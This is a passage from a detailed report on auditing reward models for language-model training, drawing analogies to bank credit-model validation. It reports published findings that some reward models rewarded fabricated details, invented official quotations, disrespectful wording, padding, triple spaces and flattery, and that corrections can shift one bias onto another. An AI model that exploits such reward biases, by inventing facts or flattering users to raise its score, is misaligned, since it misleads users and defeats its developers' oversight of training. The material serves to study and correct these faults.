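The German study gives some evidence of what validation can achieve. Supervisors delayed approval of models that gave unsatisfactory results, and banks had to show that a model neither overpredicted nor underpredicted defaults. Estimates for loans whose models were still awaiting approval were accurate or slightly too cautious. The prospect of a review may have kept them accurate, though banks also had less to gain from a low estimate at that stage. No one has compared these banks with similar ones that faced no validation, so we don't know how much worse their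 models would have been without it.

Banks could publish how many models they changed, restricted or rejected because of validation, and AI developers could do the same for reward models from the start. These figures would give outsiders some evidence of whether internal reviewers had any influence.

### Outcomes analysis without outcomes

Most of this procedure would transfer easily to reward models. Developers can keep an inventory, state each model's purpose, document the data and give independent reviewers the power to refuse approval. Outcomes analysis is the hardest part, because for most answers no later event, such as a loan default, shows whether the model's prediction was right. If a reward model predicts that 77% of raters would prefer one answer to another, the developer can check this only by asking more raters.

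Comparing a reward model with new raters' choices would test whether it predicts what raters choose, but not whether they choose well. If raters tend to prefer confident answers even when they are wrong, new raters with the same tendency will confirm the reward model's mistake. This resembles testing a credit model on held-back data, which the agencies did not accept as back-testing in 2011. Asking experts or a stronger AI system may produce better judgements, but it is still benchmarking.

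The 2011 guidance recommends outcomes analysis to check the quality of expert judgement in models that rely on it. Reward models rely on human judgement more than almost any credit model does, but this check is available for them only where a program can verify the answer.

Developers can also observe how the policy behaves after training, but that is too late for an audit done before training. For credit models that take years to back-test, the agencies suggested adding early-warning measures that begin soon after a bank introduces the model. The nearest equivalent for a reward model would be a short trial of reinforcement learning, after which people who had not seen the reward model's scores would judge the policy's answers.

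If back-testing is impossible, the guidance tells banks to inform senior managers and pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding how to use it. A developer could similarly cap how far reinforcement learning may move the policy from its starting model, and require a new validation before raising the cap.

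## Explaining why a reward model prefers one answer to another

Suppose a reward model gives answer A 3.1 and answer B 1.9, and an auditor wants to know why. A lender explaining a rejection can start from the list of inputs to its credit-scoring model, but the auditor has only two pieces of text and a reward difference of 1.2. The auditor can rewrite the answers and see how the rewards change, which requires no access to the reward model's internals. Another approach is to split the score into named parts.

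### Rewriting an answer until the preference flips

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from a list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in each answer and rewrites the text around them, making the higher-scored answer worse in that respect and the lower-scored answer better. These copies, each changed in only one respect, are called counterfactual rewrites. The reward model then scores each rewrite against the other original answer. If the preference flips, the attribute counts as strongly relevant to the original choice.

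The method does not always find a rewrite that flips the preference. On short answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers, at least one rewrite of each answer flipped the preference in 80% of comparisons about helpfulness and 69% of those about harmlessness. On HelpSteer2, where answers are much longer, the figure was 33%. Long losing answers were hard to improve enough to make them win.

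Rewriting an answer to see whether a preference flips can reveal that two reward models agree for different reasons. In one comparison, two models of the same design both preferred an answer that withheld private details about a phone number. Making that answer less assertive, less relevant or less appropriate flipped the first model's preference. None of those changes flipped the second model's preference, but a rewrite that handled the private information less sensitively did. Only the second model's training data had included examples about harmlessness.

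When GPT-4o added disrespectful language to an answer that declined to help with betting on dog fights, the second model gave the answer a higher reward. Jiang and colleagues found similar behaviour in two larger reward models.

Whether a preference flips also depends on how far apart the two answers' rewards were to begin with. Suppose making A vaguer lowers its reward from 3.1 to 2.2. The preference flips if B's reward is 2.5, but not if it is below 2.2. The absence of a flip therefore doesn't show that vagueness is unimportant. The method also tests only a preset list of attributes, so it can't show that a reward model gives higher rewards to answers that repeat the question unless someone has included that attribute.

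### Testing a reason in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the explainer, to read two answers and propose reasons for the higher score in its own words rather than from a preset list. Another language model adds the behaviour named in each reason to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. A reason passes if the reward model's score rises after the addition and falls after the removal, even if the preference between the two answers does not flip.

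Here is an invented example in which A and B explain how to fix a leaking tap.

| Proposed reason | B, originally 1.9, after adding it | A, originally 3.1, after removing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the repair in numbered steps | 2.6 | 2.7 | Passes both tests |
| Warns the reader to turn off the water | 2.3 | 3.2 | Passes only the first |
| Ends by offering more help | 1.8 | 3.2 | Fails both |

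The warning might fail the second test because A mentions the water supply elsewhere, so deleting the warning only shortens the answer. The warning could still be part of the reason A beat B.

The same test supplies the explainer's training data. The explainer first learns to imitate reasons that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of answers. It then proposes several sets of reasons for each of 4,000 pairs, and further training makes it more likely to write reasons like those that passed the test. The explainer is specific to one reward model, so an auditor would have to train a new one for each model.

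He and colleagues tested explainers on 300 new pairs, with three reasons for each pair. The table gives the share of reasons that passed both tests. The ranges cover explainers built from three different language models.

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer before feedback | RewardExplainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 32–33% | 44–48% |
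| Skywork V2 | 23% | 35% | 25–28% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 36–40% | 43–45% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, but more than half of the reasons still failed. Passing is also easy, since a change of 0.01 in the right direction is enough. If every rewrite moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter of the reasons would pass both tests.

The contrastive explanations did worse than that, although the comparison did not use their own flip test. GPT-4o chose three attributes from the preset list for each pair, and those attributes then had to pass the two rewriting tests. They passed the addition test alone only 25–30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. This may be because an attribute counted as a failure if it did not distinguish the two answers, which left the rewriter nothing to add or remove. If so, the pass rates combine mistakes about the text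 with mistakes about the reward model.

### Why 82–92% accuracy is a weaker result

RewardExplainer's reasons also predicted the reward model's preferences 82–92% of the time. For this test, a language model reads both answers and one reason, then picks the answer that fits the reason better. The prediction is correct if that answer had the higher reward. The test uses only the original answers and their existing rewards.

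Because the explainer knew which answer had won when it wrote the reason, it could predict the preference correctly by naming anything true of the winner and not of the loser. If answer A were both longer and more accurate than answer B, and the reward model ignored length, "gives a longer answer" would predict the preference correctly but explain it incorrectly. GPT-4o's reasons predicted 75–79% of preferences, but only 35–38% of the reasons passed both rewriting tests.

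### What a rewrite measures

In one of He and colleagues' published examples, a user asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs. An answer explaining that a laptop has no legs got a reward of 3.6, and one claiming it typically has four got −3.1. All three proposed reasons passed.

| Reason | Rise when added to the lower-scored answer | Fall when removed from the higher-scored answer |
|---|---|---|
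| Explains what the object is before answering | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Clears up a possible misunderstanding | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| Describes the object's physical structure | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 12.8 | 3.3 |

The gap between the answers was 6.7. The rises add up to almost twice that and the falls to about half, whereas Shapley contributions would add up to exactly 6.7. The reasons probably overlap. Describing a laptop's flat base or clearing up the misunderstanding would greatly improve an answer that does neither, but once an answer has the description, clearing up the misunderstanding again adds little. It would be a mistake to report that the physical description was "worth" 5.7 points, or even that it mattered more than the introductory explanation.

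A rewrite can also change more than the reason describes. Another user asked why waves are always on land, and one proposed reason for the preference was that the better answer invited the user to specify the type of wave. The rewriter added that invitation to the worse answer in place of a stray question about waves on the moon. The reward rose by 2.5, but removing the stray question may have caused part of the rise. Removing the invitation from the better answer lowered its reward by only 0.3.

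Two language models gave the rewrites average marks above 9 out of 10 for making small, targeted edits, but one of the two had also written them. An audit should have people check a sample.

### Using the reasons to correct a reward model

To look for faults, He and colleagues took 50 pairs per reward model and kept the reasons that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with human raters. A language model merged these reasons into general patterns, such as padding, polished wording and undue confidence. One pattern was a small difference in wording, "you should expect" instead of "you can expect".

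GPT-4o then wrote each pattern into answers that people had rejected, and a separate check removed pairs in which the preferred answer was no longer clearly better. This left 528 to 811 pairs per reward model. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained each reward model further on the mix. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same total amount of ordinary data. The table shows scores on two benchmarks that test whether surface tricks fool a reward model.

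| Benchmark and reward model | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench, FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RewardHackBench, RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RewardHackBench, Skywork V2 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench, FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| JudgeBiasBench, RM-Mistral | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBiasBench, Skywork V2 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

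On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced at least 60% of each improvement. The targeted pairs made a bigger difference on JudgeBiasBench, except for Skywork V2, which had little room to improve on either benchmark. Scores on a general benchmark rose or fell by less than two points. These are all tests of the reward model, so they do not show whether a policy trained against the corrected version would behave better.

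Someone still has to decide which patterns are faults. For example, RewardExplainer's list of suspect patterns included stating precise uncertainty ranges, which is good practice unless the policy invents the numbers.

### ArmoRM's nineteen labelled scores

A developer can also build a reward model whose score is divided into labelled parts. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an answer that owes 40% of its score to helpfulness and 60% to length. A developer could see from that split that the reward model favoured long answers, and could adjust the parts' weights.

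The reward model ArmoRM predicts 19 separate ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network uses the prompt to give each rating a weight, so that safety can count for more in a question about weapons than in a maths problem. The reward is the weighted sum of the ratings, with weights that are never negative and add up to one.

Most of the ratings tended to rise with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one. They chose the multiple so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. The correction may not hold for other kinds of answer.

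Because the weights depend only on the prompt, they are the same for both answers in a pair. The score difference is therefore exactly the sum of each attribute's contribution, as it is on a credit scorecard. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.4 and A's corrected helpfulness rating is 0.3 higher than B's, helpfulness contributes 0.12 to the difference. ArmoRM was also more accurate on RewardBench than the ordinary reward model from which its developers built it, scoring 89.0 against 83.6.

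The breakdown is only useful if the rating labelled "helpfulness" measures helpfulness. One researcher's informal audit in 2026 checked how often each rating was higher for the answer that people had preferred. A rating counted as valid if it was right for at least 65% of pairs and the result was statistically significant.

| Dataset | Pairs | Valid ratings |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 800 | 1 of 19 |
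| RewardBench | 2,985 | 17 of 19 |
| HelpSteer2 | 799 | 18 of 19 |

The only rating valid on HH-RLHF was also the only one not valid on HelpSteer2. An auditor who used only HH-RLHF would have rejected nearly all the labels, and one who used only RewardBench would have accepted nearly all of them.

The HH-RLHF result is weak evidence that the labels are wrong. Raters judged some of that dataset's pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and a refusal can be both less harmful and less helpful than the other answer. The verbosity rating matched human choices only 39% of the time, but a perfect measure of verbosity would also match less than half the time if raters usually preferred the shorter answer.

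HelpSteer2 allows a better test because its raters graded each answer on separate scales. The audit selected pairs that differed mainly on one scale and checked the rating with the matching label. The verbosity rating was right for 95% of its pairs, complexity for 86% (of only 35 pairs) and helpfulness for 67%. The "verbosity" label therefore seems accurate and the "helpfulness" label loose. The helpfulness and correctness ratings also rose and fell almost together, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (where 1 is perfect agreement), so a developer learns little from a breakdown that credits a high score to one and not the other.

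### Finding features inside the reward model

The labels do not have to be fixed in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal activity from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. This restriction makes each feature more likely to respond to one recognisable kind of text. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that multiplies each feature's activity by a fixed weight and adds the results to get the reward.

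The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, an updated version of RewardBench, while a conventional reward model almost twice its size scored 71.8. Developers can also adjust the model directly by changing the weights. Changing the weight of one safety feature raised the rewards for safe answers and left other rewards largely unchanged.

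The feature names are less reliable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages that activated each feature. It named one reward-increasing feature "ethical considerations". One of the three passages published for that feature is about equality and respect, but another is a stock closing line inviting further questions. A developer who saw this feature behind a high score might credit the answer's ethics when the reward was for a polite sign-off. Up to 192 features contribute to one score, so a short list of reasons would also omit most of them, as such lists did for credit models with hundreds of inputs.

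Sparse autoencoders can also help auditors examine an existing reward model. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained one on a reward model's internal activity and looked for features that were much more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o then rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. On a random sample of 500 features, its ratings were identical to human ratings more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. This agreement is good evidence about what the features respond to, but a feature can be more active in preferred answers without affecting the reward.

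Testing whether a feature of an answer affects the reward requires changing that feature and scoring the answer again. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to do this for formatting, by finding the features inside the reward model that respond to formatting and suppressing them while the model runs.

An experiment in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) suggests that this step matters. The last stage of a reward model multiplies its final internal state by fixed weights, so the reward splits exactly into contributions from the network's components (64 in this experiment). Nadaf then replaced each component's activity with its activity for the other answer and measured how much the reward changed. The size of a component's contribution did not predict the size of its effect, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 in a Skywork reward model and −0.03 in ArmoRM.

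For one pair, a component in Skywork's final layer contributed 5.6 to the score, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing components in the first two layers had the largest effects. Later components can perform the same function as each other, while all later computation depends on the early ones. Nadaf tested only three pairs per model, so the correlations are rough, but they show that a breakdown can add up exactly without identifying what caused the score.

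Nadaf also notes that sparse autoencoders lose some information, so when an auditor fits one to an existing reward model, part of the reward may come from activity that no feature captures. The design by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem by calculating the reward from the features alone.

### What a pair of answers supplies and what free text takes away

A reward model's preference is in one respect easier to explain than a credit score, because two answers to the same prompt can be compared with each other, whereas a lender has to choose a reference point. Rewriting an answer is also more realistic than changing one figure in a credit file, because the result is still something a policy might write.

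Unlike credit scoring, free text has no fixed list of factors, and the same difference between two answers can be described in many ways. "Uses numbered steps", "is well organised" and "looks thorough" could all describe the same passage, but each would lead to a different rewrite and might get a different result. Credit explanation tools often disagreed even when they chose from the same list of inputs, so two explainers working on free text are likely to disagree at least as much.

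The rewriting tests check whether each stated reason affects the reward, but not whether the explainer missed a more important one. An auditor could test for omissions by rewriting the lower-scored answer, B, to address every reason that passed. If B's reward rose from 1.9 to 2.9, those reasons would account for most of the gap with A. If it rose only to 2.1, most of the gap would have another cause.

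### How many failed reasons an audit could accept

As Shanklin and colleagues argue, the right test of faithfulness depends on how people will use the explanation. The acceptable failure rate also depends on that use.

An auditor looking for faults across many pairs can accept that more than half of the proposed reasons will fail. The auditor tests every reason and discards the failures, which waste little more than computing time. At a pass rate of 45%, 300 pairs with three reasons each would leave about 400 reasons to examine. Some of these would have passed by luck, but the same reason is unlikely to pass by luck for most of the pairs where it is proposed. Suppose the explainer proposes "sounds confident" for 20 pairs. If each has a 25% chance of passing by luck, about five will pass, and the probability that 12 or more do is about one in 1,000.

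Repeating a test with the same rewriter does not protect against a mistake the rewriter makes every time, such as tidying the text whenever it adds something. Someone should therefore repeat the test with a different rewriter before a developer retrains a reward model to remove a supposed fault, because a false pattern would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. A reasonable limit would be that at most one in ten of the patterns that passed the first test fails the second.

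Certifying the reasons for one score difference requires much more. If each reason has a 45% chance of passing and the chances are independent, all three reasons for a pair will pass only 9% of the time. For all three to pass 90% of the time, each would need a pass rate of about 97%. The auditor could report only the reasons that passed, but about one pair in six would have none. Each pass would also show only that the reward moved in the right direction. A certificate should require a minimum effect size, consistent results from several rewrites, and evidence that the reasons together account for most of the gap. No method described here has met that standard.

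## Testing a reward model for length, flattery and other proxy features

To test for a proxy feature, such as length or flattery, the auditor measures how much the feature adds to the reward on average across hundreds or thousands of answers. The result only has to be right on average, whereas an explanation of one score difference has to be right about that pair of answers. The average is also closer to what a developer needs to know, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever usually increases the reward.

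### What a feature earns on average

The quantity to measure is the average change in reward when an answer gains one feature and stays the same in every other respect. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write it as

average effect = E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))].

Here x is a prompt, Y(1) is an answer with the feature, Y(0) is the same answer without it, R is the reward and E is the average over prompts and answers.

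Comparing the average rewards of long and short answers does not isolate the effect of length, because long answers may also be correct more often. Suppose long answers average 2.5 points and short ones 1.0, but 80% of the long answers are correct and only 30% of the short ones are. If a correct answer earns 3 points more than an incorrect one, the difference in correctness explains the whole 1.5-point gap, and length might add nothing to the reward.

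An auditor can instead use counterfactual rewrites, but the language model that writes them may make other changes too. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos. To see how much this matters, Reber and colleagues put typos into film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. Beginning with a vowel should have no effect on the reward. These are the rewards for one review:

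| Version | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the typos caused that difference. RATE compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite. Neither has typos, so the estimated effect is zero. Across the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the other two methods wrongly estimated a penalty that grew with the number of typos.

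The correction works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score equally with and without the feature. The first condition is harder to meet for length, because a rewriter asked to lengthen an answer may add facts, and the estimate would then include their effect on the score. The wording of the instruction also partly determines what the test measures. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60.

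On several leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mostly a product of poor measurement. Developers designed one reward model to correct several faults in an older model, FsfairX, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the newer model improved less on length than it seemed to, and it may have started penalising complexity.

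*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also found that reward models favored the styles of particular language models.

RATE can report the average change in reward separately for adding a feature to answers that lack it and for removing it from answers that have it, and the two can differ a lot. The first is more useful before reinforcement learning, because a policy that writes concise answers will start padding them if padding raises the reward, regardless of how the reward model scores trimmed versions of long answers.

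### Whether a preference survives an irrelevant change

A reward model can also fail when irrelevant changes disturb its preferences. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) start with pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn each score difference into the probability that the model prefers the better answer, then alter the pair and recalculate. If the difference falls from 1.2 to 0.4, the probability falls from 0.77 to 0.60. An accuracy benchmark would not detect this drop, because the better answer still scores higher.

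Zang and colleagues use ten alterations. Five change the prompt by adding emphasis (such as quotation marks), odd spacing around punctuation, a meaningless username, a meaningless web link, or typing errors. The other five change the answers by substituting synonyms, lengthening them, formatting them with headings and lists, translating them, or combining the last three.

The test uses the drop in probability for each pair. If an alteration has no systematic effect, a drop is as likely as a rise of the same size, so randomly flipping the signs of the drops should make no systematic difference. A program does this many times and counts how often the flipped data look at least as bad as the real data. If that happens in 4 of 999 rounds, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. A reward model fails only if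 the p-value is low and the effect size exceeds a margin set in advance. The margin is sensible because with enough pairs even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on the chat questions from RM-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether style distracts a reward model from content. They write that 21 of the models were vulnerable to both kinds of alteration, but their table marks only 15 with a significant drop in confidence from each kind, and 22 with a drop from at least one. Translation caused a significant drop in 22 models, synonyms in 20 and expansion in only four. The drop from translation is the hardest to call a fault, because a model trained mainly on English might reasonably be less sure about another language. The drop from adding a meaningless web link, which was significant in 13 models, is more clearly a fault. The models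 were much steadier on maths and code than on chat and safety.

To test whether these failures affect training, Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. They trained two policies against each, one on clean prompts and one in an environment full of the same kinds of alteration, and had GPT-5 compare the two policies' answers. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more the altered environment harmed its policy, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

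That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to audit before training, but the test conditions were favourable. Choosing reward models from the two extremes tends to strengthen a correlation. The training also used prompts from the same benchmark and the same kinds of alteration as the audit, and each policy competed only against its own clean counterpart. The result does not show that a low-risk reward model produces a better policy than a high-risk one under ordinary conditions.

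### Controlling false alarms

An audit that runs many tests will raise some false alarms. If an auditor ran ten independent tests at a 5% threshold on a reward model with no faults, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Running the same tests on 26 such models would produce about 13 false alarms in total.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With five tests and a 5% threshold, a p-value has to be 0.01 or lower to count. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and sets the threshold for each at its rank times 5%, divided by the number of tests.

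| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | At or below it? | Bonferroni threshold | At or below it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes | 0.01 | no |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | yes | 0.01 | no |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | yes | 0.01 | no |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | no | 0.01 | no |

The auditor finds the lowest row in which the p-value meets its threshold, then flags that result and every one above it. This flags four results here, compared with one under Bonferroni.

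Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. Reward Auditor uses a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that also divides each threshold by the estimated probability that the alteration has no effect. The threshold doubles if that probability is one half. If it is 1 for every test, the procedure is the same as the one in the table.

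Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice for a first screening, because a false alarm means the auditor runs another test, while a missed fault may affect every answer the policy produces.

### Finding features that nobody listed

RATE, Reward Auditor and SEAL all need someone to name the features first, but SEAL can test many at once. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) divide features into targets, which the developer wants the reward model to learn, and "spoilers", which it picks up by accident. They had GPT-4 label the answers in HH-RLHF for two targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 spoilers. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward, holding the other labelled features constant.

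One study compared a small open reward model before and after its developers trained it on HH-RLHF. The estimated effect of harmlessness on reward rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so the training had taught the model to reward harmlessness, as intended. The effect of eloquence, a "spoiler" feature that the model was not meant to reward, fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but remained positive. The trained model also disagreed with the human raters on 26% of the pairs, including 8% on which the earlier version had agreed with them.

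Some of those disagreements may be the raters' mistakes. Where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the raters, GPT-4's labels matched the raters' 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both versions agreed with them. In a separate test, a language model reworded a sample of answers without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% of pairs to 71%. Changes in how positive the answers sounded were the only significant cause of the drop.

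Omitted features can distort the estimates from SEAL's regression, just as they can distort a comparison of long answers with short ones. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to find spoilers.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a language model to search for biases. It reads several answers to a prompt along with their rewards and suggests features that the higher-scoring answers share. Other language models write versions of answers with and without each feature. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward but Claude judges the version without it to be better. The program keeps the most promising suggestions, generates variations on them and repeats the cycle. The researchers then test the remaining features on new prompts,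 using three different rewriters and a Bonferroni correction.

The researchers ran this search on Skywork V2, which then led the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates from seven of them. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and Claude. The oddest candidate was putting three spaces between words. The program reached it by accident, after one sampled answer happened to contain a typo:

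| Round | Feature | Change in reward | How often Claude preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

Auditors would probably not think to test for triple spaces. A policy would also rarely produce them to begin with, so it is unlikely to learn to use them, and this bias may never matter in training.

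More worryingly, the program found that when users asked about plausible events that had never happened, the reward model favoured answers with an invented quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues then tested false details in general and found that they raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of that size implies that raters would choose the fabricated version about 93% of the time, whereas Claude chose it 16% of the time.

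The search also showed that a preference can depend on the topic. Skywork V2 strongly favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts. An average over all prompts can therefore hide a large effect in some of them.

The researchers planted biases in a reward model to estimate what the search might miss. The language model could often identify these biases, even when they were small compared with the other variation in reward. It did best when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the feature. Features that are rare before reinforcement learning are easier to miss, and the training can make them common.

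Two other methods produce candidates for testing. He et al. merged their explanations of individual pairs into six suspected faults in one reward model. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search of the preference data. On RewardBench 2, the search found known patterns involving length and apologetic refusals without being told to look for them. But in the questions about following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidates was significant.

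Benchmarks are a poor substitute for such searches. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an early Skywork model scored 49.3% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer. The Skywork V2 model that Wang and colleagues examined scored 86.5%. It had largely learned to ignore the benchmark's misleading style cues, but it still gave extra reward for triple spaces and made-up facts.

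### Opinions and dialects

Some features of an answer, such as the opinions it expresses, can be associated with particular groups of people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every option in multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. Elle then converted the scores into percentages, as if each reward model were a population of respondents, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

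The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best. The models' rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67. Agreement was strongest for income groups, at 0.91, and almost absent for citizenship, at 0.05. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education, while people with more extreme political views ranked lower.

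The models had not necessarily learned Southern opinions, because a reward model that scores all the options about equally will produce nearly even percentages, which resemble the answers of any divided group. Most of the results also date from the third quarter of 2024, so they describe old models.

Elle also tested for stereotypes. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell without more information. One of the seven reward models never gave its highest reward to a "can't tell" answer, though the models showed no common pattern. Prompting the reward models to represent a particular group had very little effect on the opinions they rewarded, so a developer can't rely on a prompt to correct them.

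Dialect is the closest equivalent in reward modelling to a proxy for race in credit scoring. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models generally preferred replies in White Mainstream English, even when the user wrote in African American Language. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to steer those users towards the mainstream dialect.

Newer results are less uniform. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) compared texts with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English. Words found only in the African American English texts earned higher rewards in isolation than words found only in the Standard American English texts. In complete reasoning problems, the effect of dialect depended on the task and the reward model. An auditor who scored only single words would have concluded that the models favoured African American English, so dialect tests need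 whole answers from the tasks the policy will perform.

A high benchmark score offers no assurance here either, which is the argument of *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

### When correcting one fault feeds another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that if an audit finds a reward model favours length too much, subtracting the reward for length can simply shift the problem to another feature. Suppose, for example, that a policy can write three answers to a question, and the reward is the sum of the answer's quality, a bonus for length and a bonus for sounding confident.

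| Answer | Quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Reward | Reward without length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Short and careful | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Short and overconfident | 1.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The correction removes the length bonus exactly but leaves the confidence bonus unchanged. The overconfident answer now wins, and quality drops from 2.0 to 1.2.

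Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether the true quality of the policy's answers changed after training, and whether any unwanted feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

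No score calculated only from a fixed set of audit answers can always tell success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection apart, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit data the same and varies only the starting model. Four starting models lead to the four outcomes. The auditor can distinguish the outcomes by also examining answers from policies optimised against the original and corrected rewards, provided the true quality and all the relevant features are measured.

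As a demonstration, the researchers trained a small Llama model against Skywork V2 and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels.

| Measure after training | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
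| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have found no problem. The policy's confidence also became a less reliable indicator of whether its answers were correct. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

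The experiment clearly shows that a length penalty can reduce accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about careful corrections. The researchers chose the size of the penalty without estimating how much Skywork V2 overvalued length, and a smaller penalty might have done less damage. Shorter answers may also be less accurate because they leave less room to work something out, in which case part of the fall in accuracy was due to overcorrection.

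Fein and Lamparth also retested two published corrections, one of which was their own. The other estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, on a set of general instructions, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction. In one case, using the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers to maths problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Fein and Lamparth's own correction improved results for four of the five reward models tested.

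Flattery and length are also connected. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. Disagreeing with someone takes more explanation, so a penalty on length could favour flattery, though it did not noticeably do so in the training experiment.

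Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. Twelve found that answers improved after optimisation but did not track the other features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model on at least two starting models, either in a short training run or by using it to select the best of several answers. The developer should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, regardless of which one the correction targeted.

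### Correcting several features together

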